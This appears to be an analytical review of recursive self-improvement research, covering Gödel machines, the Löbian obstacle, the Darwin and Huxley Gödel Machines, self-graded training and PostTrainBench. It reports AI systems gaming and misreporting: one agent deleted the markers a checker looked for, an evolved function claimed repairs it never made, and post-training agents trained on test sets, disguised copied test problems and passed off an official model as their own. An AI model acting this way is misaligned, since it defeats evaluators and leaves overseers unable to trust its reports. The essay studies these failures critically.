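
Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and "this rewrite helps" can be one of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement. They also call the Gödel machine's guarantees uncomputable, which is slightly misleading because a computer can check a finished proof mechanically and quickly.

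Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. But people adopt many changes without proof because the changes worked in trials. He could answer that utility is an expected value, so the machine might prove that a change is worth making given the trials it has seen. That seems right, but the axioms must then specify how probable each environment was before the trials began.

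### Axioms that misdescribe the world

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise argues that proof-based agents in general must assume a prior distribution over environments. If the assumption is wrong, a valid proof can lead to a bad rewrite. Suppose the lever breaks after 1,000 presses, but the axioms describe one that never breaks. The machine then spends its last 938,000 steps pressing a broken lever, even though its axioms are consistent and its proof is valid.

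Real hardware also makes errors that a simple set of axioms leaves out, and Schmidhuber suggests allowing for them by attaching probabilities to theorems. A flaw in the utility function is harder to correct. The machine can replace the function only with one that scores better under the old one, which prevents it from choosing an easier goal but also preserves any mistake the designers made. In a later paper, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) doubt that proof makes self-modification safe, because a system might optimise itself perfectly towards a flawed utility function.

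### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent as tiling itself when it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a chain of such agents, each of which builds its successor only after proving that doing so achieves the goal.

Suppose an agent and its successor both reason in a proof system $T$, and the successor acts only when $T$ proves the action safe. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove in $T$ that if $T$ proves an action safe, then the action is safe. Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents this in general, because $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$" only if it already proves $\varphi$.

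Suppose $T$ proves that sentence, and add the assumption "not $\varphi$" to $T$. The enlarged system then proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since the enlarged system is inconsistent exactly when $T$ proves $\varphi$. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

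A proof system can therefore show that its proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out. The agent would have to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions is safe, but it builds a successor to handle situations it hasn't worked through. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but the next successor would need a still weaker one, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

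The lever loop avoids the obstacle because it proves nothing. Rewrites that keep the proof searcher are more difficult. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. That may well be true if the time saved goes to the solver. But if the benefit is that later rewrites arrive sooner, the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be good, which requires it to rely on proofs in its own system that it hasn't seen. The optimality theorem still holds, but few rewrites that matter for RSI may meet its condition.

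*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) responds by weakening what the first agent has to accept. It replaces truth with a notion of assertibility and lets the second agent think but not act, so the first agent doesn't have to endorse every judgement the second might make. For a self-editing machine, this could mean preventing changes to some of its source code, so part of the machine would never improve.

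Another response is to change the logic. Löb's theorem depends on three conditions: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this problem. A machine that used one of them would still have to find its proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* instead considers a heuristic estimator, which accepts arguments that later arguments can overturn, and finds it plausible that such an estimator could trust itself. However, its estimates would not guarantee correctness as proofs do.

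### Self-modification without full proof

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber's group had worked on self-modification without proof. Their success-story algorithm let a program change itself, then undid any change that was not followed by a higher rate of reward. It measured reward over a long period, so a change got credit for helping later changes. But the rate of reward can also rise for other reasons, such as the environment becoming easier for a while.

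*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an architecture intended to control machinery such as robots and power grids in environments that nobody can fully describe in advance. AERA starts from a small "seed" of hand-written code and builds models of its environment and of itself. As it runs, it adds components and discards those that perform poorly. It represents its own structure in a readable form so that it can analyse and rewrite itself, which should also make changes easier for an engineer to inspect.

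Self-improvement in AERA is "bounded" by limited knowledge and computing resources, by the mission its designers set, and by the architecture itself. For example, AERA is not allowed to rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it could then escape its designers' constraints. Nivel and colleagues expect such a system to do its best, and exclude missions that need strictly predictable behaviour.

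Nivel and colleagues built a prototype of AERA that learned by observation to hold a real-time dialogue with people, using several channels of communication. This is good evidence that a self-modifying system with a readable structure can learn a complex task. They describe the accumulation of useful models as RSI, but showing that AERA's way of learning had improved would require a swap test between an early and a late AERA learner.

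*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* presents AERA as a proof of concept for a broader class of systems, which its authors call experience-based AI. They argue that research on RSI usually takes a candidate change as given and asks whether the agent can prove it beneficial, but that the more important question is where good candidates come from. Their answer, as Kumar (2016) describes it in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, is for the system to make very small, reversible additions without reasoning about them beforehand, then phase each one in or drop it as experience accumulates. This avoids searching for a proof, but a change that does harm only rarely could become established before there is evidence against it.

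Experience-based AI also depends on human teachers. Steunebrink wanted them to raise a system from "baby beginnings" and test its understanding before each new stage. Kumar calls this hands-on work a major difficulty because it departed from the most popular methods. This is probably much of why the approach didn't spread. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2014 that AI research had already moved from logic to statistical learning. Networks could learn from large existing datasets without a teacher for each skill.

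Most self-modifying systems now use tests instead of proofs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) keeps the idea of a certificate but makes it statistical. Its system freezes the base model and accepts changes to a small adapter and the surrounding software only when they pass a test within a fixed error budget.

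## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a program that rewrites itself and tests each rewrite instead of proving that it helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) built it out of coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, editing and running code. A coding agent is itself software, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. The DGM's claim to be recursive depends on this expectation. The agents edit only their scaffold, the code around the language model, and the model itself never changes.

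### One round of the machine

A run starts with one simple agent. It can run shell commands and view files, but it can edit an existing file only by overwriting the whole of it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, each round then goes as follows:

1. **Choose a parent.** The machine picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue.
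3. **Modify.** The parent, running on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes that improvement to its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. **Keep.** Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

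The choice of parent depends on the agent's score $\alpha_i$ and on $n_i$, the number of working children it already has. Each agent gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The strongest solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another solves 40% and has no children, which gives 0.27. The weakest solves 20%, also has none, and gets 0.05. The machine picks the middle agent about 65% of the time and the strongest only 24%.

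Keeping weak agents is useful because a good idea is often implemented badly. For example, several agents built finer-grained editing tools, but their scores differed widely. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their own parents.

People wrote the diagnosis prompt, the selection formula and the archive's rules, and the agents can't edit them. Only step 3 runs on code that earlier rounds have changed, so much of the improver stays fixed even in the full machine.

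### From 20% to 50%

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran the machine on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in six programming languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks. The score on the 50 tasks that guided the run rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best Polyglot agents on the full benchmark, where the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent did equally well on the 50 development tasks, so those tasks were not unusually easy for it. But the best agent's gain over the first was 24 points on the development tasks and only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Almost a third of the apparent gain was probably luck or a fit to those particular tasks. The full benchmark includes the 50 development tasks, so the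 gain on the other tasks may have been even smaller.

The evolved agents gained sensible new features. They could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before having a model choose the best. The extra attempts cost money, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the higher-scoring agents are more expensive to run than the original. The agents being compared therefore had unequal budgets for each task, and the original might achieve some of the same gain if it could also try several times.

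Testing each evolved agent on the benchmark it had never encountered gives better evidence for a product claim. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the original. The second gain is modest, but both results suggest that the improvements generalize beyond the benchmark on which each agent evolved.

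Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. For SWE-bench, they report a single run. The Polyglot scores appear to come from the 50 development tasks, so they show that the loop reliably raises its score on those tasks.

### What the controls isolate

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the machine with a part removed or simplified:

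| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the highest-scoring agent makes changes | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent makes changes | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version of the DGM, the original agent makes every change, so the improver stays fixed while the agents it edits keep evolving. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. A fixed improver could therefore achieve most of the DGM's gain.

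The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot support the claim that letting the improver change was worthwhile in these runs. The Polyglot difference is five tasks. Only a swap test could show that the late agents were better improvers.

The share of new agents that can still edit code is a closer measure of the skill of the agent making the changes. That share was 51.3% in the full Darwin Gödel Machine and 32.5% when the original agent made every change, or about 41 working agents compared with 26 if both versions ran for 80 rounds. The evolved agents may have been more careful programmers, but they were also editing different code, which could have been easier to change without breaking.

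The archive made a larger difference than self-modification. A machine that always modified its latest working version gained 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one poor change weakens every later version. Always modifying the best version so far, which is roughly what the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another system from 2025, does, closed well over half of the gap with the full archive. The rest of the archive's benefit came from also modifying weaker agents.

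The full run cost more than twice as much as the controls, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls, and the frozen version's gains did taper off early. That is a fair reason to use the DGM, but it doesn't show how much more the frozen version would have improved with another $12,000.

### Self-editing agents that game the test

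In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet used tools. When it had a long history to read, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and made-up results without using the tool. The researchers checked each agent's logs for certain markers to score how well it avoided this.

One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the check used to detect the fault, but the fault was still there. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. A loop that selected agents by score alone would have returned the first agent as its best result. Zhang and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the code. They had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible.

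A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the agent can edit the code that produces the record. The more candidates a loop tries, the more likely it is to find a loophole, and a candidate that cheats successfully will tend to outrank one that makes real but partial progress.

The main SWE-bench run also had a possible loophole, because the diagnosing model could see the benchmark's private tests and might have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications and found no hard-coded solutions. Memorised answers also wouldn't help an agent on a different benchmark. The improvement to 50% was probably real, but that judgement relies on the inspection and the transfer tests, since gaming could have produced the same score.

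### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours high-scoring agents as parents, which makes sense only if high-scoring agents produce good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their machine, the HGM, rates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

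Clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best member of an agent's clade can be expected to have when the run ends. If the run correctly identifies its best agent,

$$\mathrm{CMP}_{\pi}(T,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(T_B,a)}U(a')\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the current family tree, $\pi$ is the rule for growing it, and $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out. $C(T_B,a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that final tree, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves.

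Nobody can know the CMP during a run, so the HGM estimates it by pooling the tests that the clade has taken so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by all members of the clade}}{\text{tests taken by all members of the clade}}.$$

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and all six agents have attempted 20 tasks. A passed 10 and its children passed 8 and 6, so A's estimate is 24/60, or 40%. B passed only 8, but its children passed 11 and 14, so B's estimate is 33/60, or 55%. The DGM's formula would choose A as a parent almost twice as often as B, because A's own score is higher and both have two children. The HGM would prefer B. (Both machines would most often choose B's better child, which has the highest score and no children yet, so the disagreement is about when to go back to an older agent.)

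The HGM also gives more tests to agents that are doing well, which pulls the pooled average towards the best members of the clade. If B's better child attempts 40 more tasks and passes 28, B's estimate rises to 61/100. The machine runs these tests one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak child early. It adds new agents slowly, at a rate that would give about 55 agents after 800 tests. To choose a parent, it draws a random value for each agent from a distribution based on its clade's results and picks the agent with the highest value. The distribution is wider when there are fewer results, so an agent with little evidence against it can still be chosen.

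Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that a machine that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses the same amount of resources, and that finding proofs uses none. The last assumption removes the main practical difficulty of the original design, which is the resources needed to search for proofs. The theorem also does not guarantee that the pooled estimate is close to the true CMP.

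Wang and colleagues call CMP a measure of an agent's ability to improve itself, but it also reflects the value of the code its descendants inherit. B's descendants might do well because B is good at modifying code, or because B has a useful search tool that any competent improver could build on. A swap test in which A and B each modify the same third agent would separate the two explanations.

### How well the clade estimate works

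To check their estimate, Wang and colleagues let each method finish its run, then compared its predictions with the best score that each agent's descendants had reached. They left out the branch containing the best descendant when computing the HGM's estimate, because that branch includes the score being predicted.

With each prediction weighted by the number of tests behind it, the correlation on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench was 0.285 for the DGM, 0.444 for SICA and 0.778 for the HGM. The DGM and SICA both base their predictions on the agent's own score. Without the weighting, the HGM's lead over the DGM was much smaller, at 0.512 to 0.406. On Polyglot, the HGM led clearly both with weighting (0.626 to 0.383) and without it (0.873 to 0.357).

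An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts how well its descendants do. The HGM's advantage is harder to interpret. Its estimate pools more tests than a single agent's score, and the reduction in noise alone would raise the correlation. The best observed score in a clade also tends to rise with the number of descendants, even if they are all equally good. The HGM produces more descendants in the clades it rates highly, so its predictions may be partly self-fulfilling. The methods also grew different trees, so their correlations come from different sets of agents.

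In a direct comparison, each method started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. The HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. Judging by the percentages, the HGM also led by two tasks on Polyglot. SICA finished third on both, but on SWE-bench it ran into repeated errors less than halfway through. No repeated runs were reported, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in processor time was much clearer. The HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the DGM used 1,231, partly because the HGM can test and modify many agents at once without waiting for the slowest.

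A longer run raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark. The run used 8,000 tests across all 500 tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on a related benchmark after removing every task that overlapped. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same model. The evolved agent's lead over SWE-agent is one task out of 207, so "human-level" is a fair description, but the result doesn't show that the evolved agent is better.

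Some of the changes such a machine keeps may do nothing. Wang and colleagues print part of a modification that they describe as letting an agent refine itself repeatedly within one step. Much of the added code is a function for resolving errors automatically. It identifies an error, records a message such as "Would attempt to install Python module", and reports that it attempted a resolution, but it never makes the repair. A reader can discover this in a few minutes, whereas a benchmark would need many runs to distinguish a useless change from a slightly helpful one.

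### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM's agents can't change how the machine decides what to work on next. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the DGM so that they can. In the new system, DGM-Hyperagents, an agent can modify both how it does a task and how it proposes and applies further changes.

An editable improvement procedure matters most outside coding. In the DGM, the skill that the benchmark measures is close to the skill needed for self-modification. But an agent that grades essays can become an excellent grader without getting any better at editing code. If its improvement procedure is editable, the system can work on that procedure directly.

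A swap test is still needed to show whether the edited procedure is better, and the Hyperagents comparison that the census reclassified doesn't qualify as one. The most informative test would use a domain that neither the original nor the evolved procedure had worked on. If the evolved procedure still won, its advantage in making improvements would not depend on one kind of task.

### Plain search or a better model

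Besides keeping the best of many answers, Chen and colleagues suggest two other ways to spend a recursive system's budget without recursion: running a fixed improver for the same number of proposals, or running a larger search from the initial system. The DGM's frozen version resembles the fixed improver, but it was run with less than half as much money as the full DGM.

At its success rate of 32.5%, the frozen version would need about 126 rounds to match the full machine's 41 working agents. At $10,000 for 80 rounds, that would cost roughly $16,000, still well below the full machine's $22,000. Extra rounds might not have helped much, since the frozen version's gains had already slowed. But at least 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench didn't need a changing improver, and with equal spending that number could only have been the same or higher. Giving the original agent several attempts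 at each task might have produced some of the gain for even less money.

A better model is the other obvious alternative. Zhang and colleagues put different models into the original and evolved agents:

| Benchmark | Model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
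| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original agent raised its score by 17.8 points, slightly more than the whole DGM run did. With either Claude model, the evolved scaffold added only about one point. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but that seems too strong a claim for Polyglot, where the run may mainly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

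On SWE-bench, by contrast, moving the original agent from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet didn't help, but the evolved agent gained 9.5 points from the same change. The original tools apparently held the newer model back. A scaffold can thus help much more with one model than with another, which makes it difficult to divide the credit between scaffold and model.

In the HGM experiments, evolution added 5.3 points on unseen tasks to an agent using GPT-5 mini, and replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in the evolved agent added another 8.7. Before evolution, the GPT-5 mini agent had only a shell and already solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified. This is higher than the DGM's final 50.0%, though the task sets and time limits differed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models have made simpler scaffolds sufficient on current coding benchmarks, but they expect harder work to still need components such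 as external memory and parallel workflows.

The DGM and the HGM can't improve the model they run on, because its weights are frozen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script, but they didn't attempt this because of the computation it would take.

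## Systems that train models: self-graded training and PostTrainBench

Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, some systems change a model's weights, mainly in two ways. A model can train on answers it wrote and graded itself, or an agent can plan and run another model's training.

### Training on one's own grades

STaR, the 2022 method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning, needs questions with known answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) removed that requirement by having the model write several answers to each question, rate them, and train to prefer the ones it rated higher. The development signal is then the model's own ratings. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, conclude that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

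Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's judgments of its own answers can diverge from their correctness. In each round, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. It then trained to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou audited the model on 1,319 unused problems, with an answer key that had played no part in training. Across three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% on average, while the share that was correct went from 21% to 20%.

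If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects, the gap between the judge's score and the truth is

$$(1-a)f-am.$$

By the end of one run, the judge was accepting 91% of the wrong answers and rejecting about 4% of the correct ones. With 20% of answers correct, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.04, or about 72 percentage points.

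The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept that share high by preventing the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The headline figure therefore overstates the danger for a model doing easy arithmetic normally. It is more relevant to problems at the edge of a model's ability, where most answers are wrong. A self-improving system would presumably spend much of its time on such problems.

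A control experiment used the same training algorithm but rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed, so training against the judge had caused the inflation. Zhou also had the original, untrained judge grade the model's answers. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the model had learned to make more convincing mistakes. Judges from other developers shared this weakness, which is the shared bias $\lambda$ in the census. Training against a panel of three judges that all had to agree didn't prevent the problem. A larger judge outside the panel accepted 56% of the wrong answers before this training and 85% after.

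The effect doesn't appear in every run. With another model, Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed about level in the other two. A researcher who ran the loop only once could easily have missed the problem.

When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers. When Zhou just told it to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72%. The rule depends on a judge that can solve the problem, and Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these when it reasons. On programming problems, the same rule made a weaker judge slightly worse. When Zhou based the reward on the judge's independent solution, the false acceptances disappeared, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

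Less extreme divergence may be more typical. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, its error rate on the feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven external benchmarks, the gains in successive rounds were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points. Improvement on these benchmarks had almost stopped by the last round, and scores on three of them fell.

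### A robot that passed its tests

A loop can also go wrong when it is graded by physical tests instead of the model's opinion. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot. They edited its skills and installed existing vision and planning models, but trained no weights. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. A proposed skill change had to fix a recorded failure on replay before it was tested against the old version on new scenes and on a task the agents never saw.

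The loop ran for 123 rounds over several weeks and kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the fridge task. In each of the last twenty rounds, it failed to find the top shelf in three of the four test scenes and failed to grasp in the fourth.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a change raises the success rate of one step by $\Delta p$, the whole task's success rate rises by

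$$P(\text{reaching the step})\times\Delta p\times P(\text{finishing after it}).$$

Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of attempts and finishes the task after 10% of successful grasps. Raising grasp success from 50% to 80% then adds only 0.15 percentage points to task success. In round 118, a new grasping skill did better in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the target fridge task still failed in all five remaining rounds. The audit of that skill was probably sound, but it only showed that grasping had improved.

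Some of the tests were also wrong. One treated every point within a sphere around the arm as reachable, so the agent learned to park the robot exactly at the sphere's edge, where it couldn't grasp anything. Other tests were too easy. If the old version already succeeded on every fresh scene, a new version didn't have to beat it, and the loop accepted about two dozen changes based on replays the agent had already seen. Contact physics also added noise. When Wang reran fresh-scene comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

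The agents failed on the top shelf for another reason. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was highest. The agents tried to make up for this with geometry, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. A vision-language model, which interprets the image as a whole, found the right shelf in all four views that Wang tried. The agents installed such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's software never called them.

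Wang's study is one long experiment without controls, and other robot loops have succeeded. Wang cites ENPIRE, in which coding agents brought real robots to near-perfect success on dexterous tasks, helped by dedicated software for resetting the scene and checking the outcome. Still, evidence about the process is harder to get in robotics than in software. Luo and colleagues point out that each trial takes robot time and causes wear, and that restoring old software doesn't repair a broken object. To claim that a loop is repeatable, researchers must run the whole loop several times, which multiplies the robot time and wear.

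### When the evaluator changes

Replacing a faulty evaluator makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose a writing agent gets 60 from a lenient judge in one round and 55 from a strict judge in the next. The writing could have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, an extension of the Huxley-Gödel Machine in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. It handles a change of evaluator as follows:

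1. Between checkpoints, the evaluator stays fixed, so all scores from that period share a standard.
2. At a checkpoint, new evaluators compete with the current one on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. A challenger takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher.
3. After a replacement, the machine deletes every score the old evaluator gave and tests agents again.

Deleting the old scores mattered, because in a control run that kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. The gaps between checkpoints double to limit retesting. If each replacement meant repeating every earlier test, replacing the evaluator after 1, 2, 4, ..., 512 tests would add 1,023 repeats to a run of 1,024 tests, while replacing it after every test would add more than 500,000.

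The fixed examples make the evaluators comparable with each other but, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng note, they don't make the graded work comparable. Comparing early and late work requires one fixed panel to grade both. Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers read papers by different AI writers. The panel accepted 38.8% of the papers from a writer that had evolved with its evaluators, and 21.8% from one that had evolved against a fixed evaluator at a similar search cost. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen machine, but the advantage remains without it, with averages of 42% and 26%. However, one reviewer accepted 2% of the co-evolved writer's papers and another accepted 81%, so the rates give little idea of how good the papers are.

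The result for mathematical proofs is weaker. Iacob and colleagues report that their best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, while a hand-built one scored 4.07. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the evolved prover scores 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08 when the panel excludes the machine's own grader.

### PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions and uses tools. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this work alone. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no training data or starter code. There are 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with seven benchmarks. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation code, or submit a different model. A language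 model checks each run for violations, and any run it flags receives the base model's score.

PostTrainBench compares the agent's models with the developers' official instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Such post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours and aims at general ability, while the agent has ten hours and a single target. The baseline therefore doesn't show what an engineer could do under the agent's conditions.

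The overall score weights each benchmark by

$$w_i=\frac{1}{\text{official score}_i-\text{base score}_i}.$$

Base models score 7.5% overall and official models 51.1%. With these weights, an agent's position between those two figures equals the average share of the gap it closes across the seven benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the paper, scored 23.2%, which means that it closed 36% of the gap on average:

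| Benchmark | Base | Opus 4.6 | Official | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
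| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |

These figures overstate what the agent achieved. Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%, so closing 61% of that gap only brought the models up to chance. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt raise their overall score to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Progress beyond that should be more informative.

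Agents have beaten the official models on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. That comparison favours the agent, because Google was training a general-purpose assistant.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of Opus 4.6's score about six months later. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*, a leaderboard from May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 25.3% and GLM-4.7 at 31.9% when the agent uses ANDES, a tool for generating training data. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 36.6% in August, and LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* lists MiniMax M3 at 37.1%. These last two sites each list only one model, and Wizwand puts the official baseline at 44.8%, so none of the three sites' scores is strictly comparable with the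 paper's. If 37% is about right on the original scale, the best agents now close around two-thirds of the gap.

Some of the recent gains come from people improving the agents' tools. GLM-4.7 scored only about 20% without ANDES. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes AutoTrainess, another such system, as an interface that incorporates human expertise in training. These scores measure an agent together with the methods its designers built into it.

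### Cheating on the training task

Rank and colleagues found 23 violations when they extended their evaluation to more agents. Opus 4.6 committed 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it put test problems into its training data and changed the function names, apparently to hide their origin. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all of GPQA, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5, after several failed training attempts, submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own work.

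GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule that it had earlier followed. About two and a half hours into a run, it noted that the rules forbade using OpenAI's API to generate training data. Several hours and many failures later, it used the API for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its context by then.

PostTrainBench also suggests that more capable agents break the rules more often, because the highest-scoring agent broke them most often. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations in any run.

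Since a flagged run gets the base model's score, the overall score depends on both how well an agent trains models and how well it follows the rules. Opus 4.6 might have scored higher if it had cheated less. Violations that the judge misses raise the score, so an agent could also appear to improve by getting better at hiding them.

### Tuning a plan without changing it

An agent can get better results by carrying out its plan more skilfully or by choosing a better plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, as summarised by Turing Post, separates the two in 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train models, with 5,111 completed training runs. The agents raised average benchmark performance from 10.4% to 23.0%, but they tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases. Most of the time they adjusted settings within their first plan.

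The choice of plan often depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually updated all of a model's weights, while Codex CLI tended to use methods that train only a small number of parameters. Methods also varied little in PostTrainBench, where every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

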